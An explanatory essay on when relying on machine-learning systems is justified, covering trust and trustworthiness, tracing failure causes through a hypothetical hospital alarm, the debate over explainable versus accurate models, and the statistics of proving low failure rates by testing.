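# When reliance on a machine-learning system is justified: trustworthiness, tracing the causes of failure, and assurance

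## Reliance, trustworthiness and failure causes

In machine learning (ML), a computer fits a program's behaviour to examples, whereas in conventional programming people write that behaviour as rules. An ML-driven system is the whole arrangement of people, software and equipment in which the fitted program, called the model, influences what happens. Such systems price insurance, help diagnose disease and steer vehicles. A system's stakeholders include anyone who relies on it, is responsible for it or is affected by it, and they have to decide when relying on it is reasonable.

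Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, computer scientists at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, wrote in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023) that many groups want to be able to rely on machine-learning systems for particular purposes but doubt their trustworthiness, safety and "traceability for failure cause". They think part of the problem is that most technical assessments examine a component, such as how accurate the model is, how it copes with disturbed inputs or which features drove an output, while trustworthiness and social harm arise in the whole system. They consider component tests useful, but when they wrote, no systematic way of combining the tests into an argument for assurance, meaning grounds for justified confidence, had gained adoption.

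### Reliance and its four terms

A stakeholder relies on a system when they act on the assumption that it will serve a given purpose under given operating conditions, meaning the range of places, users and inputs the system is intended for. If the stakeholder, system, purpose or operating conditions change, the reliance may no longer be justified.

A hypothetical hospital installs a system to warn staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is about to get worse. Every hour, software collects the patient's heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and latest blood results from the electronic record. A model turns these readings into a score between 0 and 1, and if the score reaches a threshold, an alarm goes to the duty nurse's phone. The nurse examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor.

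The nurse relies on this system for one shift and perhaps eight patients. She assumes that an alarm justifies leaving another bedside. She may also assume that, without an alarm, she need not check a patient more often than scheduled. This second assumption is riskier because nothing prompts her to test it. The hospital manager relies on the system across all wards for a whole year, having planned staffing in the belief that alarms will reduce the number of patients whom staff find too late. One missed patient does not refute that belief. The regulator who permits the sale relies on the manufacturer's claim that the system performs as well in other hospitals as in those that supplied the data. The patient relies on the whole arrangement to detect if he gets worse, probably without knowing that it includes a model.

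Evidence that would satisfy one of these people may be nearly useless to another. A detection rate averaged over ten hospitals is directly relevant to the regulator's decision, but a nurse on a transplant ward can learn very little from it if the cases included few transplant patients.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An operator may trust a device but not use it because there is no time to switch it on or the effort outweighs the benefit. A nurse who has little trust in the alarms may still answer every one because hospital policy requires it.

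Lee and See were concerned with people who rely on automation when they should not, or reject it when it would help. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. "Calibration" is Lee and See's term for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust exceeds the automation's capabilities in overtrust and falls short of them in distrust. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while other researchers define it as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the two most cited definitions, describes the intention to rely as the result of weighing the attitude against perceived risk.

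Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that would justify relying on it for a stated purpose, whether or not anyone trusts it. Computer engineers developed a similar idea, dependability, well before the current interest in ML. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". Since every real system fails sometimes, the paper adds the criterion that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A specification has to state the acceptable frequency and severity, along with the environment of use, so judgements of dependability are also relative to a purpose and to conditions.

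Avižienis and colleagues use the word "trust" differently from Lee and See. They define it as "accepted dependence", and the acceptance may be explicit in a contract, unthinking, or even unwilling where the dependent party, like the hospital patient, has no alternative. They measure trust by how far the dependent party lacks safeguards against the other's failures, so a ward that gives up its routine night rounds after the alarms arrive has come to trust the system more, even if every nurse on it is sceptical. In Lee and See's terms, the ward's reliance has grown.

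More recent documents break trustworthiness into lists of characteristics. An influential example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the agency is revising. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the framework, lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness, and accountability and transparency as bearing on all the other characteristics. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) sorts the terms in the literature into eight categories, from functionality to ethics.

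These lists are useful reminders of what to examine, but they do not specify how much of each property is needed to justify relying on a system in a particular case. Some definitions also risk including properties that encourage reliance without justifying it, such as a confident tone or a polished screen. Chance and colleagues, for example, define a trustworthiness quality as a property that "promotes reliance or enables adoption" in the view of stakeholders. They guard against this risk by requiring objective assessment against standards, but acknowledge that standards are still lacking for several qualities, including fairness.

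### How a model gets its behaviour

The hospital's model starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers collect records of past admissions and label each one 1 if staff moved the patient to intensive care within the next twelve hours and 0 if they did not. The formula gives each record a score *p*. A second formula, called the loss, measures how far the score is from the label. A common choice is −ln *p* when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is 0. For a patient labelled 1, the loss is 1.61 if the score is 0.2 and 0.22 if the score is 0.8.

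Training is the search for parameters that make the average loss small. For each parameter, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average loss, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then test whether the model does well on patients whose records they kept out of training.

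People make many decisions in this process, including which admissions to collect, what the label stands for and where to put the threshold, but nobody writes a rule such as "sound the alarm if the breathing rate exceeds 25". The relation between readings and score is learned from the data and spread over all the parameters. Automotive engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) likewise said that models and datasets determine what a perception system does, so anyone tracing its behaviour has to follow them as well as the code.

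The label, transfer to intensive care, records what staff did and only indirectly reflects how ill the patient was. If doctors at this hospital seldom moved very old patients to intensive care, training will produce low scores for very old patients, and those scores will be correct as measured by the loss. Jatho and colleagues found a similar gap between the stated aim of risk scores for prescription drugs, which was to prevent overdoses, and the target that the scores actually served.

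### From fault to failure

Avižienis and colleagues also supply the standard terms for describing how systems go wrong. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never affect the delivered service.

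A program that calculates drug doses from body weight shows clearly how a fault leads to an error and then to a failure. Its programmer forgot to convert pounds to kilograms on one input screen. That omission is the fault, and it stays dormant as long as everyone enters kilograms. When a clerk enters 154 pounds, the program stores 154 kilograms instead of 70, which is the error, and then displays more than double the proper dose, which is the failure. If the program had rejected implausible weights, it could have stopped the error before it caused harm. Engineers can find the fault, correct it, and enter 154 pounds again to confirm that the program displays the right dose.

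The chain also runs from one system into the next. The wrong dose is a failure of the calculator and an external fault for the infusion pump that receives it. Even in ordinary software, the chain is not always easy to trace. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the development faults left in large and complex software are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and external request, and are very hard to reproduce.

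Suppose the hospital's system gives an 84-year-old woman a score of 0.52 at two in the morning. The threshold for an alert is 0.60, so the system doesn't send one. At six the nurse finds her seriously ill.

People can disagree about whether a failure occurred at all. If the manufacturer promised that the system would catch 80 per cent of deteriorations, one miss is compatible with the promise, although the nurse got no warning when she needed it. The taxonomy defines failure by the function that the system should perform, so a service can comply with its written specification and still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification. The taxonomy acknowledges that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

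The error is even harder to identify. In the calculator, the weight should have been 70, and anyone who checked could see that it was 154. The model computes many intermediate values between the readings and the score, and no designer specified what any of them should be. Even the score is not clearly wrong. If about half of all patients who score 0.52 get worse, the score is accurate for the group, and this patient was one of those who got worse.

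Without a definite error, the search for a fault has no clear stopping point. The training records may have contained too few patients of her age, or the label may have been a poor stand-in for illness. The laboratory's analyser was out of service that night, and the software had filled in her missing blood result with the hospital average, as its designers intended. The manager had also raised the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 in the spring because nurses were getting too many false alarms. Which of these counts as a fault depends almost entirely on what someone has "adjudged or hypothesized", whereas those words matter little in the case of the calculator.

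### The counterfactual test of a cause

By the usual test, a condition is a cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) cites work by Gössler and co-authors that applied this test to fault analysis in real-time and embedded systems.

Suppose investigators rerun the night with the patient's true blood result, and the score is 0.63. That is above the threshold of 0.60, so the alarm would have sounded, and the missing result passes the test. They then leave the result missing and restore the old threshold of 0.50. The score of 0.52 is now above the threshold, so the raised threshold passes as well. Both conditions were necessary for the alarm to fail, so neither would have caused the failure alone.

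The test does not rank the two conditions. The manager can correctly say that the threshold was harmless until the analyser broke down, and the laboratory can correctly say that a missing result was harmless until somebody moved the threshold. Calling one of them "the cause" adds a judgement about which condition was abnormal, who had a duty to prevent it, or what is easiest to change. That judgement reasonably depends on purpose, so an engineer looking for something to repair may choose differently from a court deciding who should answer for the harm.

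It may also be that no other part malfunctioned after the analyser went down. The software filled the gap as designed, and the threshold was where the manager had set it. Jatho and colleagues, drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, stress that accidents can result from unforeseen interactions between components that all work properly, and give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. An investigation that looks only for a broken part will miss such causes.

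Redundant conditions create the opposite difficulty. If the nurse's phone had also had a flat battery, neither restoring the blood result alone nor charging the phone alone would have changed anything. Tested one at a time, neither condition appears to be a cause of the silence. Investigators have to vary conditions in combination to see that the two together made the difference. The test also assumes that someone can work out the alternative to a condition. That is easy for a threshold but much harder for a condition such as "too few patients of her age in the training records", where the alternative is a different model that nobody has trained.

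### Traceability

Investigating any of these questions requires records. Kroll (2020) describes accountability as a relationship in which one entity answers to another. The overseer can then judge each situation on its facts, without writing a general rule in advance, but only if the overseer has access to those facts.

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) treats traceability as the principle that would make them available. In this account, traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Records of the system's construction and operation must connect with each other and with the aims of governance, and a person must be able to understand both the mechanism and the decisions behind it. Kroll drew these requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them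 with the tools available to practitioners, and found gaps between the two.

A log of the night at the hospital would record the time, the readings, the score of 0.52, the threshold of 0.60 and the absence of an alarm, which is enough to reconstruct the event. It would not record that the threshold had been 0.50 until the spring, who changed it, or what evidence the manager had about the patients the change would affect. It would also omit the designers' reasons for filling gaps with an average and for using transfer to intensive care as the label. Kroll's account covers all of this, most of which happened long before the patient was admitted.

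Other definitions of traceability are narrower, and people who use the word may be promising less than a listener assumes. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes the software engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability as the degree to which "a relationship can be established" among items such as requirements and system elements. Such links need not explain anything. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), which concerns an AI agent that can send messages and modify files, uses the word for reconstructing a single action from its inputs, intermediate decisions, memory and tool use. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to Kroll by defining traceability as linking outcomes back to design choices, data use and responsible parties.

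Provenance is narrower still. It is the record of where data, code and model versions came from and how people changed them. This record is often missing. Azarang describes an automated release process that approved a new version of an AI system based on fourteen evidence records. In all fourteen, the field identifying what was tested was empty. He then surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing and running software, and found none that by default records a tamper-evident fingerprint of everything that shapes an AI system's behaviour, including the model version, its instructions and its tools. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and the survey covers what vendors document, which may differ from what their products do. NIST plans work on logging, provenance and forensic evidence for AI incidents, and possibly on common concepts for tracing the behaviour of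 AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

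## Is a good record enough, or must causes be known?

A hospital whose alarm has caught most deteriorating patients for years may see little reason to ask how the model does it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain. But a record describes past conditions, and people who want to inspect a system's workings worry about what happens when conditions change. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers spanning six years on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor any movement towards one.

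### The argument from a reliable record

Blackman and Veerapen identify the philosopher Alex John London as the leading advocate of putting accuracy first. London argued in 2019 that a less accurate diagnostic tool harms patients whom a better tool would have spared, because it misses more disease or raises more false alarms. Anyone who prefers the less accurate tool must therefore point to a benefit that outweighs the harm. London thinks that in medicine an explanation often cannot provide that benefit, because knowledge of the causes of disease is fragmentary and careful trials are frequently a better guide to what works than the theory behind a treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without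 knowing why it works. London concludes that when trials show that a system is more accurate than the alternatives at some task, its opacity is no reason to reject it for that task.

He would therefore limit each system to tasks where trials have established its accuracy, test it on data from varied settings, and audit it as clinical conditions change.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises physicians against straightforward uses of opaque systems, but calls the comparison with aspirin and lithium the best objection to its own case. One reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient she considered, and can decide against the drug if the patient belongs to a group that was barely represented in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with a model's training data in the same way. She can if the developers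 disclose the data, but this helps only with recorded differences, such as age or ethnicity.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, used the theory of knowledge to reach a similar position about computer simulations. A large simulation runs through far more steps than anyone could check, so if justified belief required checking every step, nobody could justifiably believe its output. They turned to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman illustrated the view with an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely only if it came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from a bad one.

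On their version, computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time. They can establish this from outside, without surveying the computation, and Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence:

- verification that the program solves the intended equations, and validation of its results against measurements;
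- robustness analysis, which looks for results that differently built models share;
- the history of successes and failures of the techniques used;
- expert knowledge.

In one case of robustness analysis, two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although the share of people affected differed by 5 to 10 per cent. Durán and Formanek also require reasons for thinking that the sources are reliable, which ordinary reliabilism does not require.

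Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning. He treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which is "not merely a matter of track record". His example is a network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to sort identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the first result was not an artefact of overfitting. Durán still argues that the network's output cannot justify believing that someone is a criminal, because criminality depends on law and social circumstances, and the network has no connection with what is known about either. Computational reliabilism therefore requires both a good record and background knowledge that makes sense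 of it.

The account leaves open how much of each is enough. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) acknowledge that people seldom have all the relevant indicators of reliability and may give too much weight to the few they have. They also ask whether doctors may keep relying on a generally reliable system after it has declared a cancer patient healthy. The account allows for occasional errors but gives the doctors no way to tell whether this one was isolated.

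### The argument for models that people can inspect

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. She means models whose form developers constrain so that people can use them or so that they fit what is known about the subject. Examples include a short list of rules and a score that can only rise as a certain reading rises.

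Her argument begins with the need for people who use a model's output to notice mistakes and add information that the model lacks. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not realise that she has to consider it separately. The score also depends on more than 130 entries. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake.

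Rudin then argues that a second model, built afterwards to explain the opaque one, cannot meet this need. An explanatory model that always matched the original could replace it. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which ones. Even when the outputs match, the two models may use different features. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data she used, so a user could conclude from an explanatory model that a defendant's race produced his score when the original never used race.

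Her remaining premise is that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy where the data consist of meaningful, structured features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which exposed faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS.

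Other evidence partly supports this premise. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts that Hoadley, working on credit scoring, found that models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well and that added complexity gained him nothing. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited margin. It also describes a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off and found that the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. Rudin herself accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. The attempt to build it into large language models is recent.

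*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* maintains that after-the-fact explanations, even approximate ones, can help clinicians understand what a system does and justify their decisions. Experiments are needed to determine whether such explanations improve those decisions. Durán and Pozzi raise a different problem, which also affects inspectable models. Someone may see that a model classified a mole as melanoma because it was asymmetrical and wider than 6 millimetres, and still not know whether the classification is correct. Finding out requires comparing classifications with outcomes, so even Rudin's models need a record of how well they perform.

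### Two systems with the same record

Suppose a hospital tries out two alarm systems, and each gives about 100 wrong scores in a million, or one in 10,000. System A's errors come from brief electrical disturbances, which are equally likely for any patient at any hour. System B gives a wrong score whenever the patient's blood result is missing, and only then. At this hospital, one result in 10,000 was missing, so the hospital could not distinguish the systems by counting errors.

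A second hospital closes its laboratory at night, so one result in 100 is missing. Over a million scores there, system A again makes about 100 errors, while system B makes about 10,000.

The difference follows from how a failure rate is made up. Let *p* be the share of cases in which some condition is present, *a* the failure rate when it is present and *b* the failure rate when it is absent. The overall rate is then

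*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

For system A, *a* and *b* are both 0.0001, so *p* does not affect the overall rate. For system B, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the overall rate equals *p*. The trial measured only the overall rate, but predicting the rate at the second hospital requires *a*, *b* and the new value of *p*.

The first hospital could have told the two systems apart without knowing how either worked, by recording whether the blood result was missing each time a system made an error. But someone would have had to suspect that missing results mattered, and a patient's record contains hundreds of details that might matter. Knowing how the system works narrows the search. An engineer who knows that the software replaces missing results with an average will check those cases first.

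Real models can differ in a similar way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that many models can do equally well on the training objective while working differently inside. Two models with nearly identical accuracy can yield opposite explanations of whether a feature raised or lowered a score. The paper's approach fixes in advance which concepts a model uses and how to trace an output to them, so separate training runs at least yield explanations in the same terms.

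### Extending reliance to new conditions

A record is enough when the purpose and conditions stay the same and the failure rate is acceptable. A hospital that has tried two systems on its own wards can choose the one with fewer errors, provided that the errors are equally serious and the trial was long enough. It doesn't need to explain how either one works. System B is as good a choice as system A as long as the laboratory keeps its present hours.

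Durán and Formanek say that a process reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all things being equal. For system B, a similar situation has to be one where blood results go missing about as often, and no one could learn this from a count of errors.

Drugs raise the same problem, but London's critics think it is less severe. In a reply that Blackman and Veerapen quote, the critics observe that doctors often apply the results of drug trials in ordinary practice, whereas a model's performance can drop at another hospital in the same city. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology had a similar difficulty in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its outputs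 matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnoses.

In the Thai case the cause was conditions in the room, which people could discover without understanding the model's parameters. Causal knowledge is thus broader than interpretability. It includes how staff take the photographs and what they do with the results. Rich Caruana and colleagues discussed a neural network that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. The score was right as a forecast of deaths under existing care, but it would have been dangerous to use it to decide who could safely go without intensive care. Caruana's group preferred a transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London took the case to show that users must apply a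 system only to the exact question for which it has been validated.

London's remedy for a hospital that does not know the causes is to run a new trial before relying on the system. A trial would expose system B quickly, since one score in 100 would be wrong. It works less well for rare conditions, or where nobody finds out the correct answer. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, warns that opaque models moved to a new population may fail without anyone noticing until harm occurs.

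### Repairing the system

Once the engineers know that a missing blood result triggers system B's errors, they can program it to withhold the score and alert the nurse in those cases. This inconveniences staff at the second hospital, but all the scores system B still gives are correct. System B is then safer than system A, whose errors have no trigger that a rule could exclude.

Running a second copy of system A may catch its errors. If disturbances strike independently, both copies will go wrong on the same patient only once in 100 million cases, and a disagreement between them signals an error. A second copy of system B would not help in this way, because both copies go wrong every time a result is missing. A hospital that knew only the error rate the two systems share could not tell which repair its system needed.

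Developers can also retrain a model on more data without finding out why it failed, and this may well reduce its errors. But the result is a different model, and the old record covers only the original. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, treat a retrained model as a copy and define four grades of trustworthiness for it, based on how many of the original's outputs it preserves and how closely. This comparison shows how much has changed, but not whether the old fault is gone. Establishing that requires either knowledge of the fault or a new record of how the model performs on the cases that used to fail.

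### Assigning responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Makers and operators are usually responsible for what a machine does because they can foresee and control its behaviour. A machine that learns may act in ways they could not have foreseen. It then seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine, so nobody is responsible for any harm it causes.

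One reply is that people remain responsible for deciding to use an unpredictable machine, even if they could not have predicted the particular act. If one of system A's errors harms a patient, a good record provides much of the evidence needed to judge whether accepting one error in 10,000 was reasonable, given the alternatives. If conditions are stable, the record may also be all an insurer needs to price a promise to compensate anyone the system harms, whatever the cause.

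For System B, nobody can judge who is to blame until someone has connected the errors with the missing results. If the manufacturer knew about the missing results and sold the system without a warning, the manufacturer is to blame. If it gave a warning and the second hospital's manager ignored it, the manager is to blame. If nobody knew, blame depends on who should have looked.

Blackman and Veerapen object that critics of opaque systems often confuse using such a system with letting it decide. A clinician who treats its output as one piece of evidence still makes the decision and can answer for it. This applies to the nurse who receives an alarm, but when no alarm sounds she has no output to weigh.

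People affected by a decision may also want reasons when the system's overall record is excellent. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair procedure requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A patient who loses a place in intensive care to someone else can't challenge the decision with an error rate. He needs to know which facts counted against him, in case one of them was wrong.

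### Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, and on that definition people can trust a machine. Many philosophers think trust requires more. A lamp that fails may disappoint its owner, but it cannot betray him, so Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". On some accounts this factor is goodwill towards the person who trusts, and on others it is a commitment that the trusted party ought to honour. A model has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so on these accounts it is a mistake to speak of trusting one. On a third account, trust requires only a rational estimate that the other party will perform as expected. A machine can meet that requirement, although critics object that the account describes mere reliance.

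Some defenders of trust in AI avoid the difficulty by placing the trust in the designers and developers. Others define trusting a system as relying on it without monitoring it.

The choice between these views affects what assurance must cover beyond the evidence on the model. That evidence stays the same, since system B fails on missing results whatever its users call their attitude. If only people can have commitments, someone must show that the manufacturer will tell its customers when it discovers a new condition under which the system fails, and that a particular person has the authority to switch the system off. If trust means relying without monitoring, someone must show that monitoring is unnecessary, but system B does need monitoring at the second hospital.

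## What testing can show statistically

On London's view, a hospital may rely on an opaque alarm system once trials have established its accuracy. How long the trials must be depends on the failure rate the hospital will accept. Showing that the system gives at most one wrong score in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases, which a large hospital could collect. It takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that a driverless car kills no more people per mile than human drivers do.

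### How many cases without a failure

Suppose the true probability of a wrong score is *p*, and the system scores *n* independent cases. It gets all of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The hospital rules out a value of *p* at 95 per cent confidence when a system that bad would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05 gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is close to −*p*, so the minimum *n* is about 3/*p*. For *p* = 1/10,000, the exact minimum is 29,956 cases. Conversely, *n* cases without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

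A single wrong score lengthens the trial. If a system fails with probability *p* on each case, the chance of at most one failure in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, this falls to 0.05 only at about 47,400 cases. The hospital also has to fix the length in advance. If it plans to stop at 29,956 cases when every score is right, and otherwise to continue to 47,400 and allow one error, a system with that failure rate will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

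Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence" in a bound on the failure rate means that, if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be at most 5 per cent. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent probability of being good enough. If a hospital tests 100 systems against a bound of one failure in 10,000 cases at this confidence level, and 99 of them fail slightly more often than that while one never fails, about five of the 99 will pass along with the good one. Most of the systems that pass will therefore be below standard.

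### Failure rates too low to test

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) and Butler and Finelli (1993) explain that, for software in general, some systems must be so reliable that failure-free testing alone would take too long to give enough confidence in them. If a system may fail at most once in a billion hours, for example, the 3/*p* rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one machine about 342,000 years, or a thousand machines about 342 years.

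Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing an improvement takes longer, because deaths will occur during the test. Zhao and colleagues report that, by RAND's calculation, showing a death rate 20 per cent lower than that of human drivers would take 4.97 billion miles, during which about 43 people would die.

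As with the two copies of system B, the failure rates of two redundant components can be multiplied only if the components fail independently. Testing them separately therefore doesn't by itself get round the limit, even though it takes only about 60,000 cases to show that each fails no more than once in 10,000. If the second fails in even 1 per cent of the cases where the first fails, the system fails once in a million, a hundred times as often as multiplying the rates would give. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise engineers not to assume independence and to measure the correlation by experiment where they can.

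### What the calculation assumes

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the cases are independent, the conditions and the system stay the same, and somebody notices every failure. All of these assumptions are hard to meet for ML-driven systems.

The hospital's alarm produces a score every hour, so 250 patients who each stay five days supply 30,000 scores. But if the model misjudges a certain kind of patient, it will probably do so hour after hour. In the worst case the hospital has only 250 independent cases, and a test with no errors rules out only faults that affect more than about 1.2 per cent of patients. The same problem arises with a car's safety monitor, which repeatedly decides whether to override a planned manoeuvre. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, call independence "only approximate, at best"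 for such decisions.

Conditions are harder to hold constant because nobody knows exactly what they were. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) points out that no one can fully describe how often each kind of input occurs in a setting as complex as road traffic, and that a model's failures are spread unevenly across its inputs. A failure rate measured in testing is therefore a proxy for the rate in use.

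System B was an extreme example because all its errors came from missing blood results, but a trial with no errors can mislead too. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition, a trial of 30,000 patients includes about 30 who have it. Thirty successes rule out only failure rates above 9.5 per cent for those patients. At a hospital where one patient in ten has the condition, the system could be wrong in almost one case in 100, although the trial seemed to rule out anything worse than one in 10,000. Testers can tighten the bound for a rare condition by collecting extra examples of it, but only if they have thought to look for it.

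Unrecorded failures weaken the evidence from a clean run. If staff notice only half of the wrong scores, whatever their kind, a clean run of 30,000 cases rules out a rate of one in 5,000 rather than one in 10,000. Sometimes the correct answer is also in doubt. When a car brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that it needed to brake. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use a simulation, which may be wrong, to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. The nurse has the same problem when an alarm leads to treatment and the patient stays well.

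A monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but logs often record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who use such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most developers have evidence about a system before they test it, such as simulation results, design reviews and experience with earlier systems. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this evidence with the test results. An assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, then uses the results to revise those probabilities. Nobody can justify a probability for every possible rate, so when a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on details that the assessor chose for mathematical convenience.

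Zhao and colleagues instead ask the assessor for one or two defensible beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds which set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

Take the hospital's limit of one wrong score in 10,000. Suppose the developers aimed for one in a million, and an assessor who has studied their work is 90 per cent confident that they succeeded. The assessor has no view about how the other 10 per cent is distributed. The least favourable possibility puts all of it just above one in 10,000, where the system breaches the limit but is hardest to catch. It also puts the whole 90 per cent at exactly one in a million, the worst rate that still counts as success. After *n* correct scores, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

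0.9(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

The assessor's confidence reaches 95 per cent at about 7,550 cases, roughly a quarter of what the 3/*p* rule requires. An assessor who began with 50 per cent confidence would need about 29,700 cases, almost the same as the rule requires, and one who began with 10 per cent would need about 51,900. For deaths on the road, RAND's figure is 275 million miles. The same calculation gives 69 million for an assessor who begins 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for one who begins 10 per cent confident.

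The method reduces the testing needed by starting from 90 per cent confidence, so that figure needs the most scrutiny. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similarly verified systems later proved free of safety faults. They acknowledge that engineers cannot yet prove an ML design correct, and they expect the confidence to come mainly from simpler safety equipment around the model, such as a separate channel that stops the car. Without such equipment, it is hard to see what would support 90 per cent. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the developers' original target, however long the test runs.

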